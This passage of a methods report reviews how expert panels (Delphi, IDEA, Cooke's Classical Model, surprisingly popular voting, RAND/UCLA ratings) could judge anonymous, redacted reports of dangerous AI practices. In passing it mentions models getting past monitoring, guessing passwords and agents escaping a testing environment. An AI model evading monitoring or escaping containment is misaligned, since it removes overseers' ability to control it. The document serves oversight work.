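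| The expert at 0.80 stays, and the others move halfway to the mean | 0.23, 0.28, 0.33, 0.38, 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Everyone moves three quarters of the way to the first speaker's 0.10 | 0.10, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175, 0.275 | 0.165 | 0.175 |

The last row has the closest agreement by far, and its mean is just below the warning threshold of 1/6. This may be the best result of the four if the first speaker knows the safeguards well, but if the expert at 0.80 is the one who knows them, discussion has led the panel to drop a justified warning. The gap between the highest and lowest answers is the same in both cases.

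### First speakers and reputations

Talkativeness and reputation are poor signs of who should stick to their view. Dalkey cites earlier research showing that whoever talks most has a large influence on a group's opinion, and adds that how much people talk has very little to do with what they know. In the Great Barrier Reef study, participants asked to nominate experts named men 85 times and women 37 times, yet women's predictions were on average slightly more accurate. Women's 80% ranges contained the true value 81% of the time, compared with 61% for men's. The most accurate participants were those no colleague had recommended for the study.

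Writing down a private estimate before discussion takes little effort and helps protect panellists from group influence, because they can see when they are abandoning their number. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) reports an experiment in Geneva on whether foreigners should have more political rights. Some participants had to take a position at the start, some didn't, and others had time to reflect first. Those who didn't have to take a position changed their opinions most, but they learned nothing measurable, their discussion was poor, and the group influenced them most. Political rights are partly a question of values, so the result may not fully apply to estimates of danger.

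Numbers in the briefing can sway experts just as the first speaker can. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background data until after the first estimates, because experts can fix on it even when it is irrelevant. An intermediary who has a count of past accidents could send it with the first-round results. The panel needs the redacted report from the start, but not the intermediary's opinion of it.

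Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn of the opposite danger, that panellists give too little weight to other people's views. This is compatible with Dalkey's finding, because people can move too readily towards a median, which comes without any evidence, and still give too little weight to a colleague who has evidence.

### Facts that only one expert knows

A main reason for panellists to discuss a report is that they know different things, but groups are bad at bringing those things out. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, list among the known failures of groups that members talk about what they all know and don't share what they alone know. They trace the finding to work by Stasser and Titus in 1985. Psychologists use the term *hidden profile* for cases where the facts everyone knows point to one conclusion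 and all the facts together point to another.

A hidden profile could be very hard to notice in a panel. Suppose the facts known to all five experts imply a 10% probability of danger, or odds of 1 to 9. Each expert also knows one fact that the others don't, such as that the monitoring software fails on long tasks or that similar models have guessed passwords. These five facts are independent, and each multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5. Each expert alone would then arrive at odds of 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%, which is below the threshold of 1/6 (about 17%). Someone who knew all five facts would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and arrive at about 46%.

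All five experts would answer 14%, so the mean, the median and the logarithmic pool would also be 14%. All five would vote against a warning. A Delphi round that shared only the numbers would show perfect agreement and leave the estimates unchanged. The panel would discover that its members had five separate grounds for concern only if they shared their reasons.

Chance alone gives shared facts an advantage in a discussion. If each expert on a panel of five has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all five know has an 83% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. The facilitator can reduce this advantage by collecting each expert's list of outside facts before the discussion starts.

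*Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that when people voiced support for a position in a discussion, the group's opinion tended to shift towards it afterwards. The link was stronger when they justified their position well, but no stronger when their argument was new. An expert who knows something the others don't therefore needs to explain why it matters, and can't count on its novelty to get attention.

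### Feeding back reasons

The direct evidence that reasons improve estimates is mixed. Dalkey tested this by asking students to explain any second answer that fell outside the middle half of the group's first-round answers. The organisers summarised the explanations and sent them round before a third estimate. A second group went through the same rounds without seeing any reasons. The group that saw reasons was no more accurate than the second group and did not improve more.

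This was a weak test of discussion among experts, because the students couldn't look anything up and someone who half remembers a figure about African telephones has little to explain. Experts who have tested different safeguards have much more to tell one another. Hemming and colleagues cite later research in which adding one discussion to a standard Delphi process made answers more accurate. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by people who helped develop the IDEA protocol, reports that IDEA groups have also predicted well which published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. That task is closer to judging a redacted report than answering an almanac question is, since it starts from a written account that might be wrong. However, the groups may have predicted well for reasons other than their discussions.

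Discussion could also expose the reporter, a risk that didn't arise in experiments with students. One expert may recognise an unusual testing tool, and another may know which company uses it. In the Great Barrier Reef study, participants sent their comments to a facilitator, who circulated a compiled version every day. An intermediary could do the same for a panel and remove guesses about the company before circulating the comments. This is slower than a meeting, and a careless edit could remove a fact the panel needs. It still seems clearly better than a meeting of five well-connected experts when exposure could get someone fired.

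### Group size and dropout

Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting about 10 to 20 experts, although they cite evidence that groups gain little beyond 6 to 12 members. But when Dalkey drew groups of various sizes at random from the students' answers, the average error was still falling at 29 members. Large groups also agreed with each other more closely than small groups did. However, those students guessed separately about general knowledge, and a panel whose members all read the same redacted page should stop improving at a smaller size.

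Exchanging views doesn't seem to be less useful in larger panels. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to change their minds in small and large groups than in medium-sized ones, but group size had no effect on how much they improved. Belton, Wright and colleagues (2023) found no sign that exchanging written reasons in Delphi groups of up to 19 people overloaded or bored the members.

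A more practical reason to recruit extra people is that some will leave. In the Great Barrier Reef study, 101 people agreed to take part, 76 completed the first round and 58 the second, so nearly a quarter of those who started dropped out within a few weeks. IDEA leaves their estimates out of the final average. This is reasonable if the others have since learned something, but it can make a panel look less worried and more united when nobody has changed their mind. For example, if the expert at 0.80 leaves the panel of five and the others keep their answers, the mean falls from 0.36 to 0.25 and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates falls from 0.70 to 0.30.

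The organisers can check for this by recalculating the first-round average using only the experts who stayed. They should also ask anyone who leaves for a last estimate and a reason, to distinguish experts who were too busy from those who gave up arguing.

### What to keep and what to treat as habit

Combining the answers by formula has decent support, at least compared with holding ordinary meetings. Letting people revise their answers after they see the group's estimates has decent support too, but the improvement is small. The evidence for asking people to make a private estimate first is also good, although some of it comes from experiments on political opinion.

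Organisers mostly choose the number of rounds by custom. In the one experiment where Dalkey ran four rounds and panellists shared their reasons, the answers were most accurate after the second round and then got worse. He couldn't tell whether sharing reasons caused the decline, but the result gives organisers no grounds to continue until everybody agrees. Two rounds are enough unless the reporter supplies a new fact.

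Some experimental evidence supports asking experts for a range. Hemming and colleagues cite a test in which experts were less overconfident about quantities when they chose their own confidence level and the organisers rescaled the ranges afterwards. The finding may not extend to the version for single probabilities, which omits the confidence question. A panel can use the four questions for facts such as the number of users, but should be more cautious about the range around its verdict.

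None of these experiments tested SHELF's final step, in which the experts agree on a single distribution. SHELF protects experts' independent judgment better than the meetings that did worse than Delphi, because the experts write down private estimates before the discussion. But without evidence that agreeing improves a panel's judgments, the panel has little reason to give up the information in its disagreement.

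If a panel converges, the organisers should publish the first-round answers beside the final ones and ask each expert who changed their answer to explain why. Readers have reason to worry less if an expert moved from 0.80 to 0.35 after learning that someone tested the monitoring last month, but not if the expert moved because the other four gave lower answers.

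## Expert accuracy on questions with known answers

When experts still disagree after exchanging views, the organisers may want to give more weight to whoever is most likely to be right. Reputation is a poor guide to that, so some organisers test their experts with *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. They then use the scores to weight the experts' answers to the questions they care about. The best-known method is the *Classical Model*, which Roger Cooke, Max Mendel and Wim Thijs proposed in 1988. Analysts have since used it in fields from nuclear safety to volcanology and public health.

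### How the Classical Model scores experts

The model uses questions about quantities. A seed question for an AI panel might be how many people at a certain company used a new AI model in its first week. Each expert gives three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second, and a 95% chance of falling below the third.

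These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert's percentiles are right, the true value should fall in the four intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Over 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

*Statistical accuracy* measures how well an expert's actual counts match the expected ones. If *n*ᵢ is the actual count in an interval and *e*ᵢ the expected count, the test statistic is

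*T* = 2 × [*n*₁ ln(*n*₁/*e*₁) + *n*₂ ln(*n*₂/*e*₂) + *n*₃ ln(*n*₃/*e*₃) + *n*₄ ln(*n*₄/*e*₄)]

where an empty interval adds nothing. For an expert with counts of 5, 6, 5 and 4, this gives

*T* = 2 × [5 ln(5/1) + 6 ln(6/9) + 5 ln(5/9) + 4 ln(4/1)] ≈ 16.4

The analyst next compares *T* with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, as Nane and Cooke (2024) explain in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*. This standard curve shows how large such a statistic gets by chance. The accuracy score is the p-value, the probability that an expert whose percentiles were all correct would get a *T* at least this large. Here it is about 0.001. Nine of the 20 true values fell outside the expert's ranges, when only two should have, so this expert was far too confident.

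An expert could get a decent accuracy score with ranges too wide to be useful. A second measure, *information*, therefore rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the span that covers every expert's answers and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If *p*ᵢ is the probability in an interval and *r*ᵢ is that interval's share of the whole span, the information score is

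*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄)

Suppose the span runs from 0 to 1,000 users. An expert whose percentiles are 100, 200 and 500 scores 0.71. Another whose percentiles are 150, 200 and 350, a range half as wide, scores 1.30. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information, provided that accuracy reaches a cutoff. Below the cutoff the weight is zero. With a cutoff of 0.05, three invented experts would get these weights:

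| Expert | Counts (expected 1, 9, 9, 1) | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 5, 4 | 0.001 | 1.6 | 0.001 | 0 |
| B | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 59% |
| C | 3, 9, 7, 1 | 0.38 | 1.2 | 0.46 | 41% |

Expert A gives the narrowest ranges but gets no weight. Even without the cutoff, A would get only about 0.1% of the weight. Accuracy scores on a real panel often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores typically differ by a factor of less than three, so experts can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

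Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that the cutoff is there so that experts get their highest expected score in the long run only by stating what they believe. The theory doesn't determine the cutoff's value. Analysts often choose the value that gives the combined forecast, a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, its best score on the seed questions. This typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

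*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine experts answered 13 seed questions, for example about fish catches, before government agencies published the figures. The best expert scored 0.45 for accuracy and the worst about one in a billion. The panel's combined forecast scored 0.044 when all nine experts had equal weight. Weighting them by performance used only two of the experts and scored 0.93. Both methods gave similar median estimates of damage, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34% wider.

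### How many experts pass

The Great Lakes panel was not unusual. In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, only 87 of 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. The experts were established specialists answering questions about their own fields. About a fifth of the studies had no expert above 0.05, though roughly two-thirds had at least two.

The pass rate depends a lot on the test. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) applied five measures of accuracy to 530 experts from 49 studies. Under the usual assumptions, 27% of the experts passed the chi-square test at the 5% level, and between 32% and 62% passed each of the other tests. The two most lenient tests are relatively poor at detecting overconfidence, which is the most common fault. Rongen and colleagues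 recommend keeping the chi-square test for now, and they advise against a measure called CRPS because experts can raise their scores on it by giving wider ranges than they believe in.

Experts also tend to make the same errors, and choosing the best expert does little to correct an error that nearly all of them make. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions, and Nane and Cooke measured where each true value fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between experts about 2%. If 55% is taken as a rough estimate of the correlation between the experts' errors, the 20 experts were worth fewer than two independent ones.

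### Whether performance weighting improves the answer

According to Cooke, performance weighting had a higher combined score (accuracy times information) than equal weighting in 53 of 58 studies when tested on the same seed questions that set the weights. This is a weak test, because the weights were chosen to suit those questions. A fair comparison needs questions that weren't used to set the weights, but the true answers to the questions a panel was recruited for seldom arrive in time. Researchers therefore set the weights on some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

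Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on such new questions, and whether it gives experts a reason to be honest about each one. The method can reward dishonest answers because the accuracy score depends only on the four counts. An expert who knew all 20 answers could get a perfect score, with counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1, by deliberately missing two. An expert who knew that much would deserve a high weight anyway, so in practice this loophole probably matters less than performance on new questions, which Cooke (2008) called the most important issue Clemen had raised.

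*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews the tests that followed. Clemen left out one seed question at a time, weighted the experts by their answers to the remaining questions, and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they later looked at 40.

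Cooke's reply was that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Imagine two experts who put the chance that a coin lands heads at 80% and 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. Now leave out one tail. The remaining tosses contain one extra head, which makes the 80% expert four times as credible as the other. The combined forecast becomes

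0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

so the missing tail gets a probability of only 32%. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect. The weighted forecast therefore does worse than 50% on every toss, although it would say 50% if it used all the data.

The bias is real, but the example maximizes it by using two experts who are equally wrong in opposite directions. Colson and Cooke also object that removing one question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more. That is a fair criticism of the test, but also a reason to worry about the weights.

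Their own test used 33 studies. They split each study's seed questions in every possible way, using 80% to set the weights and the other 20% to test them. Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the methods were equally good. This is strong evidence that performance weighting improves the combined score, but the improvement came from narrower ranges. On the test questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones, but their accuracy score was only about 75% as high. Rongen and colleagues describe the same result as a gain in information "without sacrificing accuracy", which understates the loss of accuracy.

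Results also varied widely between studies. In one study, performance weighting got less than half the combined score of equal weighting. Performance weighting helped more when the panel's best expert was accurate, but the number of experts or seed questions made no clear difference. The tests on individual studies were small, because a study with ten seed questions leaves only two for testing.

Cooke co-wrote much of this research on his own method, although the data are public. Other researchers published a critical evaluation in 2015. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply in the same journal, objected that the evaluation had not used those data.

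*Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) separates the benefit of weighting experts from the benefit of asking them how uncertain they are. Compared with simply combining the experts' median estimates, combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved predictions by 46%. Using performance weights instead of equal weights improved them by 65% over the same baseline. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts about their uncertainty.

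They also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance would allow, so some experts really are better than others. However, Cooke estimates from a larger set of studies that the differences may be noise in a fifth to a quarter of those studies.

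### When equal weights are safer

Ten seed questions, the usual number, can reveal only very large differences in skill. Suppose the organisers fail any expert who has three or more of the ten true values fall outside their 90% ranges. A calibrated expert would have a 7% chance of failing, while an overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, would have a 38% chance of passing. With 20 questions and failure set at five or more misses, the overconfident expert's chance of passing falls to 24%.

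Short tests can also produce odd results. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues point out in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that an expert whose median was exactly right on nine of ten questions could fail, because the scoring rules place all nine correct answers in the interval just below the median.

When Hemming and colleagues applied the Classical Model to the eight groups from the Great Barrier Reef study, the typical accuracy score was 0.36 both with equal weights and with the best-scoring performance weights. The performance weights made the forecasts more informative, but in some groups they also produced best estimates that were worse than a typical individual's. They conclude that performance weighting can help but is not guaranteed to.

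Seed questions must also test the skill the panel needs. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people and their scores don't predict their accuracy in their own field. This problem is harder for an AI panel, because someone who predicts test results well may be bad at judging whether a stranger has understood what a colleague was doing.

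Performance weighting can also discard what some experts know. In 15 of the 33 studies, one version of the method gave all the weight to a single expert. That may be fine when everyone is estimating the same fish catch from the same data, but it would be a serious loss if each panel member knew a different worrying fact about the safeguards. Cooke's procedure keeps a record of the reasons given by experts who received no weight, but the combined forecast doesn't use those reasons.

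### Yes-or-no forecasts

A verdict on danger is a probability that something is true, so the percentile questions test only part of the skill it requires. Forecasting tournaments are a closer test. The best known was a five-year contest on world events organised by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won it with forecasts from ordinary citizens. The project tried training its forecasters, putting them in teams, and selecting the best as superforecasters. Colson and Cooke note that this selection amounts to giving no weight to 98% of the participants.

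If 3,000 people guessed at random on 20 even-odds questions, about 18 would get at least 16 right. Organisers therefore have to check that the people they select keep doing well on new questions. Tournament organisers can do this because their questions are resolved quickly and publicly. Forecasters can also look up the country and people involved, which a panel with a redacted report cannot.

Tournaments usually score forecasters with the Brier score, but Nane and Cooke show that a forecaster can have a good Brier score and very poor calibration. They compare two forecasters who each give the chance of rain for 1,000 days, saying 5% on 100 of them, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the calibrated forecaster, it rains exactly as often as predicted. For the uncalibrated one, it rains on 1% of the days with any forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days with any forecast above it.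 The uncalibrated forecaster gets a much better Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.17, on the scale where lower is better and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

Nane and Cooke treat this as a defect of the score. For someone who only has to decide whether to warn, though, the uncalibrated forecaster is the better choice. At a threshold of 1/6, the calibrated forecaster would cause 320 false alarms and miss 20 rainy days, while the uncalibrated one would cause 302 false alarms and miss two. The uncalibrated forecaster makes fewer mistakes of both kinds at every threshold that separates the forecasts. But its probabilities are misleading for any other use. A regulator told that a practice has a 45% chance of being dangerous would treat it as urgent, and only a long record would reveal that this forecaster's 45% means 1%.

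### Panels that judge published findings

The repliCATS project, led from the University of Melbourne, gives panels a task much closer to judging a redacted report. Small groups use the IDEA protocol to assess claims from published papers, mostly in the social and behavioural sciences. The members estimate the probability that researchers who repeated the study would find the same effect. According to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, IDEA groups have predicted well in this kind of work.

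A published paper, however, names its authors and usually states the sample size and methods, which are often the best clues to whether a result will hold up. A redacted report might lack comparable information.

The answer key can contain errors in both tasks, since a repeat study can also be wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 published effects are real, and a repeat study detects a real effect 90% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 5% of the time. A panel that knew the truth about all 100 would still be marked wrong on eight of them.

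The problem would be worse with AI practices, because danger is rarer. Suppose 10 of 100 practices are dangerous, and reviewers with all the facts recognise 90% of the dangerous ones but also call 5% of the safe ones dangerous. They would label 13.5 practices dangerous on average, and a third of those would be safe. Organisers would need at least two independent reviews of each case before using it to score anyone.

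Researchers could also use replication studies to measure how much redaction reduces panels' accuracy. One set of panels could read the full papers, while another read versions without the authors' names, the sample sizes or some of the methods. The difference in their scores would show how much each kind of detail helps, at least for scientific papers. The experiment would be cheap by the standards of this field and would put nobody's job at risk.

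### Questions that may never have an answer

Organisers may never find out whether a practice was dangerous. Two methods try to avoid needing the true answer by asking experts to predict what other experts will say.

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published the *surprisingly popular* method in 2017. Each expert votes and predicts how the others will vote. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than the experts predicted, even if it is a minority view. It assumes that people who know something unusual expect most others to miss it, while the others don't realise they are missing anything.

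Suppose that 10% of practices are dangerous. If a practice is dangerous, 40% of experts notice a technical warning sign in the report. If it is safe, 10% think they see one. The threshold for voting to warn is a 1/6 probability of danger. By Bayes' rule, an expert who sees the sign puts the probability of danger at 31% and votes to warn, while an expert who doesn't see it puts the probability at 7% and votes against. Experts who see the sign expect 19% of the panel to vote for a warning, and the rest expect 12%.

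| | Practice is dangerous | Practice is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share voting to warn | 40% | 10% |
| Average predicted share | 15% | 13% |
| Majority verdict | Don't warn | Don't warn |
| Surprisingly popular verdict | Warn | Don't warn |

The majority is wrong about every dangerous practice, while the surprisingly popular answer is right about both dangerous and safe ones. These percentages assume a very large panel. On a panel of five, one vote to warn is 20% of the votes, which exceeds the prediction and is enough to make "warn" the surprisingly popular answer. At least one of the five experts would vote to warn in about 92% of dangerous cases, but also in about 41% of safe ones. Even with 50 experts, the false-alarm rate would be about 23%.

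The method also depends on experts knowing roughly what their colleagues know. If a cyber security expert thinks everybody would spot the warning sign, they will overestimate how many colleagues do, and the sign will look less surprising. The method also can't recover a warning sign that the redaction removed.

Ezra Karger and colleagues developed *reciprocal scoring*, which works with probabilities. The organisers recruit two separate groups and score each person on how close they come to the other group's median answer. If everybody expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth. Unlike a plain opinion poll, this gives people a reason to make an effort on questions that nobody will ever settle.

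The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement. Suppose an expert thinks the early internal use of an untested model has a 31% chance of being dangerous, but expects the other group to distrust anonymous reports and say 15%. If the expert is right about the other group, and the penalty is the squared gap between the two answers, answering 31% brings a penalty of 0.026 and answering 15% brings none. An expert who has built this type of safeguard and privately believes the danger is 80% would face a larger penalty, 0.25, for answering honestly if the other group says 30%. The method would therefore push the best-informed person on the panel towards everyone else's view.

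Organisers could reduce this pressure by thoroughly investigating a random tenth of the cases and scoring the experts against the findings. If nobody knew in advance which cases would be investigated, any verdict might be checked. But investigators would need access to the facts, and Third Opinion doesn't even ask for the company's name. For a service like that, reciprocal scores are better used for research than for setting experts' weights.

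### Seed questions about AI practices

Seed questions should draw on the knowledge needed for the verdict and take a similar form. Experts shouldn't be able to look up or easily guess the answers. Hemming and colleagues add that at least two people who know the field should review the questions, and that predictions are better than questions about the past. Colson and Cooke suggest sources such as forthcoming reports, unpublished data and unusual breakdowns of existing data.

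The easiest seed questions to write for an AI panel would be about unpublished test results. For example, in how many of 200 attempts did a certain model get past its monitoring? Experts could answer with percentiles, which the Classical Model could score. These questions test how well experts estimate the quantities behind a verdict, such as how often safeguards fail, but not how well they judge a redacted, anonymous report.

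Past incidents would test that better. The organisers could take a practice whose outcome is now known, describe it as an employee might have at the time, and redact the description under the usual rules. Well-known cases won't work, because any AI safety expert who read about agents escaping from a testing environment in July would recognise the break-in at Hugging Face, even with the names removed. Experts who saw only accidents would also learn to answer "dangerous" every time, so the organisers need to include similar practices that turned out to be safe, which newspapers rarely report.

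The best source of questions with known answers would probably be companies willing to share internal reviews in confidence. An intermediary could collect descriptions of practices, along with the conclusions of reviewers who had all the facts. Someone who hadn't seen those conclusions could then redact the descriptions, since a person who knew them might unconsciously leave clues. Companies would have reason to offer cases that make them look careful, so the intermediary should choose from a complete list of reviews, though few companies may agree to provide one.

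Dangerous practices may be rare. If the real base rate were 10%, a set of 20 seed questions that matched it would contain only two dangerous cases. Organisers would do better to make half of the cases dangerous and tell the experts so. The experts' probabilities would then be too high for real reports, but the organisers could correct them. For example, a probability of 80% when half the cases are dangerous implies a likelihood ratio of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 31% at a base rate of 10%.

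Even 20 good seed questions would be too few to measure small differences in skill well. If one expert is right about 80% of cases and another about 60%, the weaker expert has an 11% chance of doing at least as well on 20 questions, and a 22% chance on ten. Third Opinion recruits new experts for each question, and asking volunteers to judge 20 old cases first would put many of them off. Several services could spread the work by sharing a set of seed cases, but each reuse would increase the risk that the answers leak.

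Until such a set exists, weighting experts equally is the sensible default. Organisers who obtain 10 or 20 seed cases could exclude experts who score very poorly on them, weight the rest equally, and publish the panel's score on those cases beside its verdict.

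## Reliability of professional panels that judge written cases

Nobody has yet built a set of seed cases about AI practices, but doctors have judged written cases in large numbers for decades. Some rate whether an operation would suit an imaginary patient described in a few lines. Others read the hospital file of a patient who died and judge whether better care would have prevented the death. Like a panel with a redacted report, they have only someone else's account to work from. Most of the research measures whether the doctors agree with one another, and only a few studies check whether they are right.

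### The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method

In the 1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to know how many patients were having operations they didn't need. Clinical trials couldn't settle the question because they rarely cover the full variety of patients that doctors see, so the researchers asked panels of experts to extend the evidence to the remaining cases. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the method.

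The organisers send each expert a review of the research and a list of scenarios. One scenario is a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased heart arteries, a weakened heart, a very positive stress test, and low to moderate surgical risk. Lists have ranged from about 200 to more than 3,000 scenarios.

Each expert first works alone, rating the operation in each scenario from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms), ignoring cost. The panel, usually 7 to 15 people, then meets for a day or two to discuss the spread of these ratings, and each expert rates every scenario again. This is the Delphi method with a meeting added, but the moderator doesn't push for consensus. The discussion is meant to separate real differences of opinion from misreadings and fatigue.

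An operation is "appropriate" if the panel's median rating is 7 to 9, "uncertain" if it is 4 to 6, and "inappropriate" if it is 1 to 3. But if the panel disagrees, the operation is "uncertain" whatever the median. On a panel of nine, disagreement usually means at least three ratings from 1 to 3 and at least three from 7 to 9.

| Nine ratings | Median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | Appropriate |
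| 1, 2, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Appropriate |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | Uncertain, because of disagreement |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Uncertain |

The second and third rows differ by one expert's rating, so the rule is rather abrupt, but it prevents a badly split panel from issuing a confident verdict, which a simple median would allow.

The "uncertain" category covers situations that call for different responses. The panel may be split, or everyone may think that harms and benefits are about equal. An individual rating of 5 is also ambiguous, because the instructions let experts use it when they can't make the judgment. If a panel judging AI dangers is split, the intermediary should ask the experts for their reasons, but if they can't judge, it should ask the reporter for the missing fact. A panel that borrows this scale should record "can't judge" separately and also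 ask experts for probabilities.

### Rating scenarios before anyone reports

The panel rates a long list of scenarios about hypothetical patients. Each rating is a conditional verdict, which a doctor later uses by finding the scenario that matches a real patient.

A panel could do the same for the early internal use of AI models. Suppose its scenarios vary by hacking ability (weak or strong), monitoring (absent, untested or tested), number of users (few or many) and whether the model can run code on company servers. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 scenarios. An employee could look up the matching scenario without telling anyone the facts that the company treats as trade secrets. The panel could publish its ratings before anybody asked, so an employer would have no question to trace. The employee would also have less to weigh up than Tom, the employee AIWI invented.

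The rating itself would be quick. Fitch and colleagues say that practised experts rate 150 to 200 scenarios an hour. Preparation takes much longer. They estimate at least six months of work for the research review alone if no earlier one exists, and they warn that new evidence makes ratings obsolete. Obsolescence is a bigger problem for AI than for surgery. The table would also cover only the dangers its writers had thought of.

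Panel members often find during the meeting that they pictured different patients when they read the same description. They then split the scenario, for example by separating patients whose stress test was negative from those whose test was inconclusive. An AI panel that disagreed about "monitored" models might find that some members had pictured a person reading logs and others had pictured an automatic filter.

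Rating a full table of cases also exposes contradictions. When a Spanish panel rated about 2,000 scenarios for heart patients, the organisers found 90 possible inconsistencies. A panel would be inconsistent if, for example, it approved an operation for a patient with a reassuring test result but rejected it for an otherwise identical patient with a worrying one. Most of the 90 were borderline cases in which a small shift by one or two experts would have changed the verdict. A panel that judges one redacted report at a time can't run this check.

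### Agreement between separate panels

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested whether different groups of experts would reach the same verdict on the same case. They studied two procedures: coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart, and hysterectomy, the removal of the womb. For each procedure, they randomly drew three panels of nine from experts nominated by medical societies. The three panels rated the same scenarios independently.

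| Question | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Is coronary revascularization inappropriate? | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Is coronary revascularization necessary? | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 70–88% | 0.51 |

*Kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

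The first row shows why agreement should be corrected for chance. Suppose two panels each call 50 of 1,000 scenarios inappropriate and give the same answer 95% of the time. They differ on 50 scenarios, so each panel must have flagged 25 that the other didn't, and only 25 were flagged by both. Two panels that each flagged 5% at random would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. Two panels looking for rare AI dangers could likewise agree on nearly every report while each disagreed with half of the other's warnings.

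When two panels give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. The two hysterectomy panels that agreed least gave different answers on 30% of the scenarios, so if each scenario has a right answer, they were wrong on at least 15% on average. Their real error rate could be much higher because panels can share a mistake, which is also why high agreement doesn't show that panels are right.

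The choice of panel mattered even more when Shekelle and colleagues applied the ratings to patients who had had the operations. The proportion of operations classified as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on which panel's criteria they used, and the proportion classified as necessary varied by 20%. They called the method "far from perfect" and concluded that it could help compare groups of patients but shouldn't by itself direct an individual's care.

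A later review, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), is more favourable. Paul Shekelle is an author of both papers, and their conclusions are compatible. The review is about measuring the overuse and underuse of surgery across many cases, where some errors on individual cases cancel out, but this doesn't help a reporter with one redacted case.

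Fitch and colleagues suggest that the method is most reliable when solid evidence exists, and there was more of it for the heart procedure than for hysterectomy. The raw agreement figures fit this, but the kappas for inappropriate use are almost identical, which weakens the support. Panels on AI practices will usually have less evidence than the panels on either procedure had, and their organisers shouldn't expect a kappa of 0.83.

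Meeting in person seems to make little difference to reproducibility. Agreement between panels that worked only by mail and panels that met, measured by kappa, was 0.57 for inappropriate heart procedures, 0.70 for inappropriate hysterectomies, and 0.76 for necessary heart procedures. Panels that meet agree with one another about as closely. An intermediary who keeps the experts apart to protect the reporter may therefore lose little, at least in consistency.

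### Checking ratings against later results

The best evidence of accuracy comes from carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a blocked artery in the neck. A panel rated it in 1984, when only one randomised trial existed. The results of six more trials came out over the next 14 years. According to Fitch and colleagues, the trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none.

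This result is impressive because the experts couldn't have known the answers. But the 44 scenarios accounted for only about 30% of the operations surgeons performed on real patients, so the record doesn't show whether the panel was right about the rest. The result also comes from only one panel judging one type of operation.

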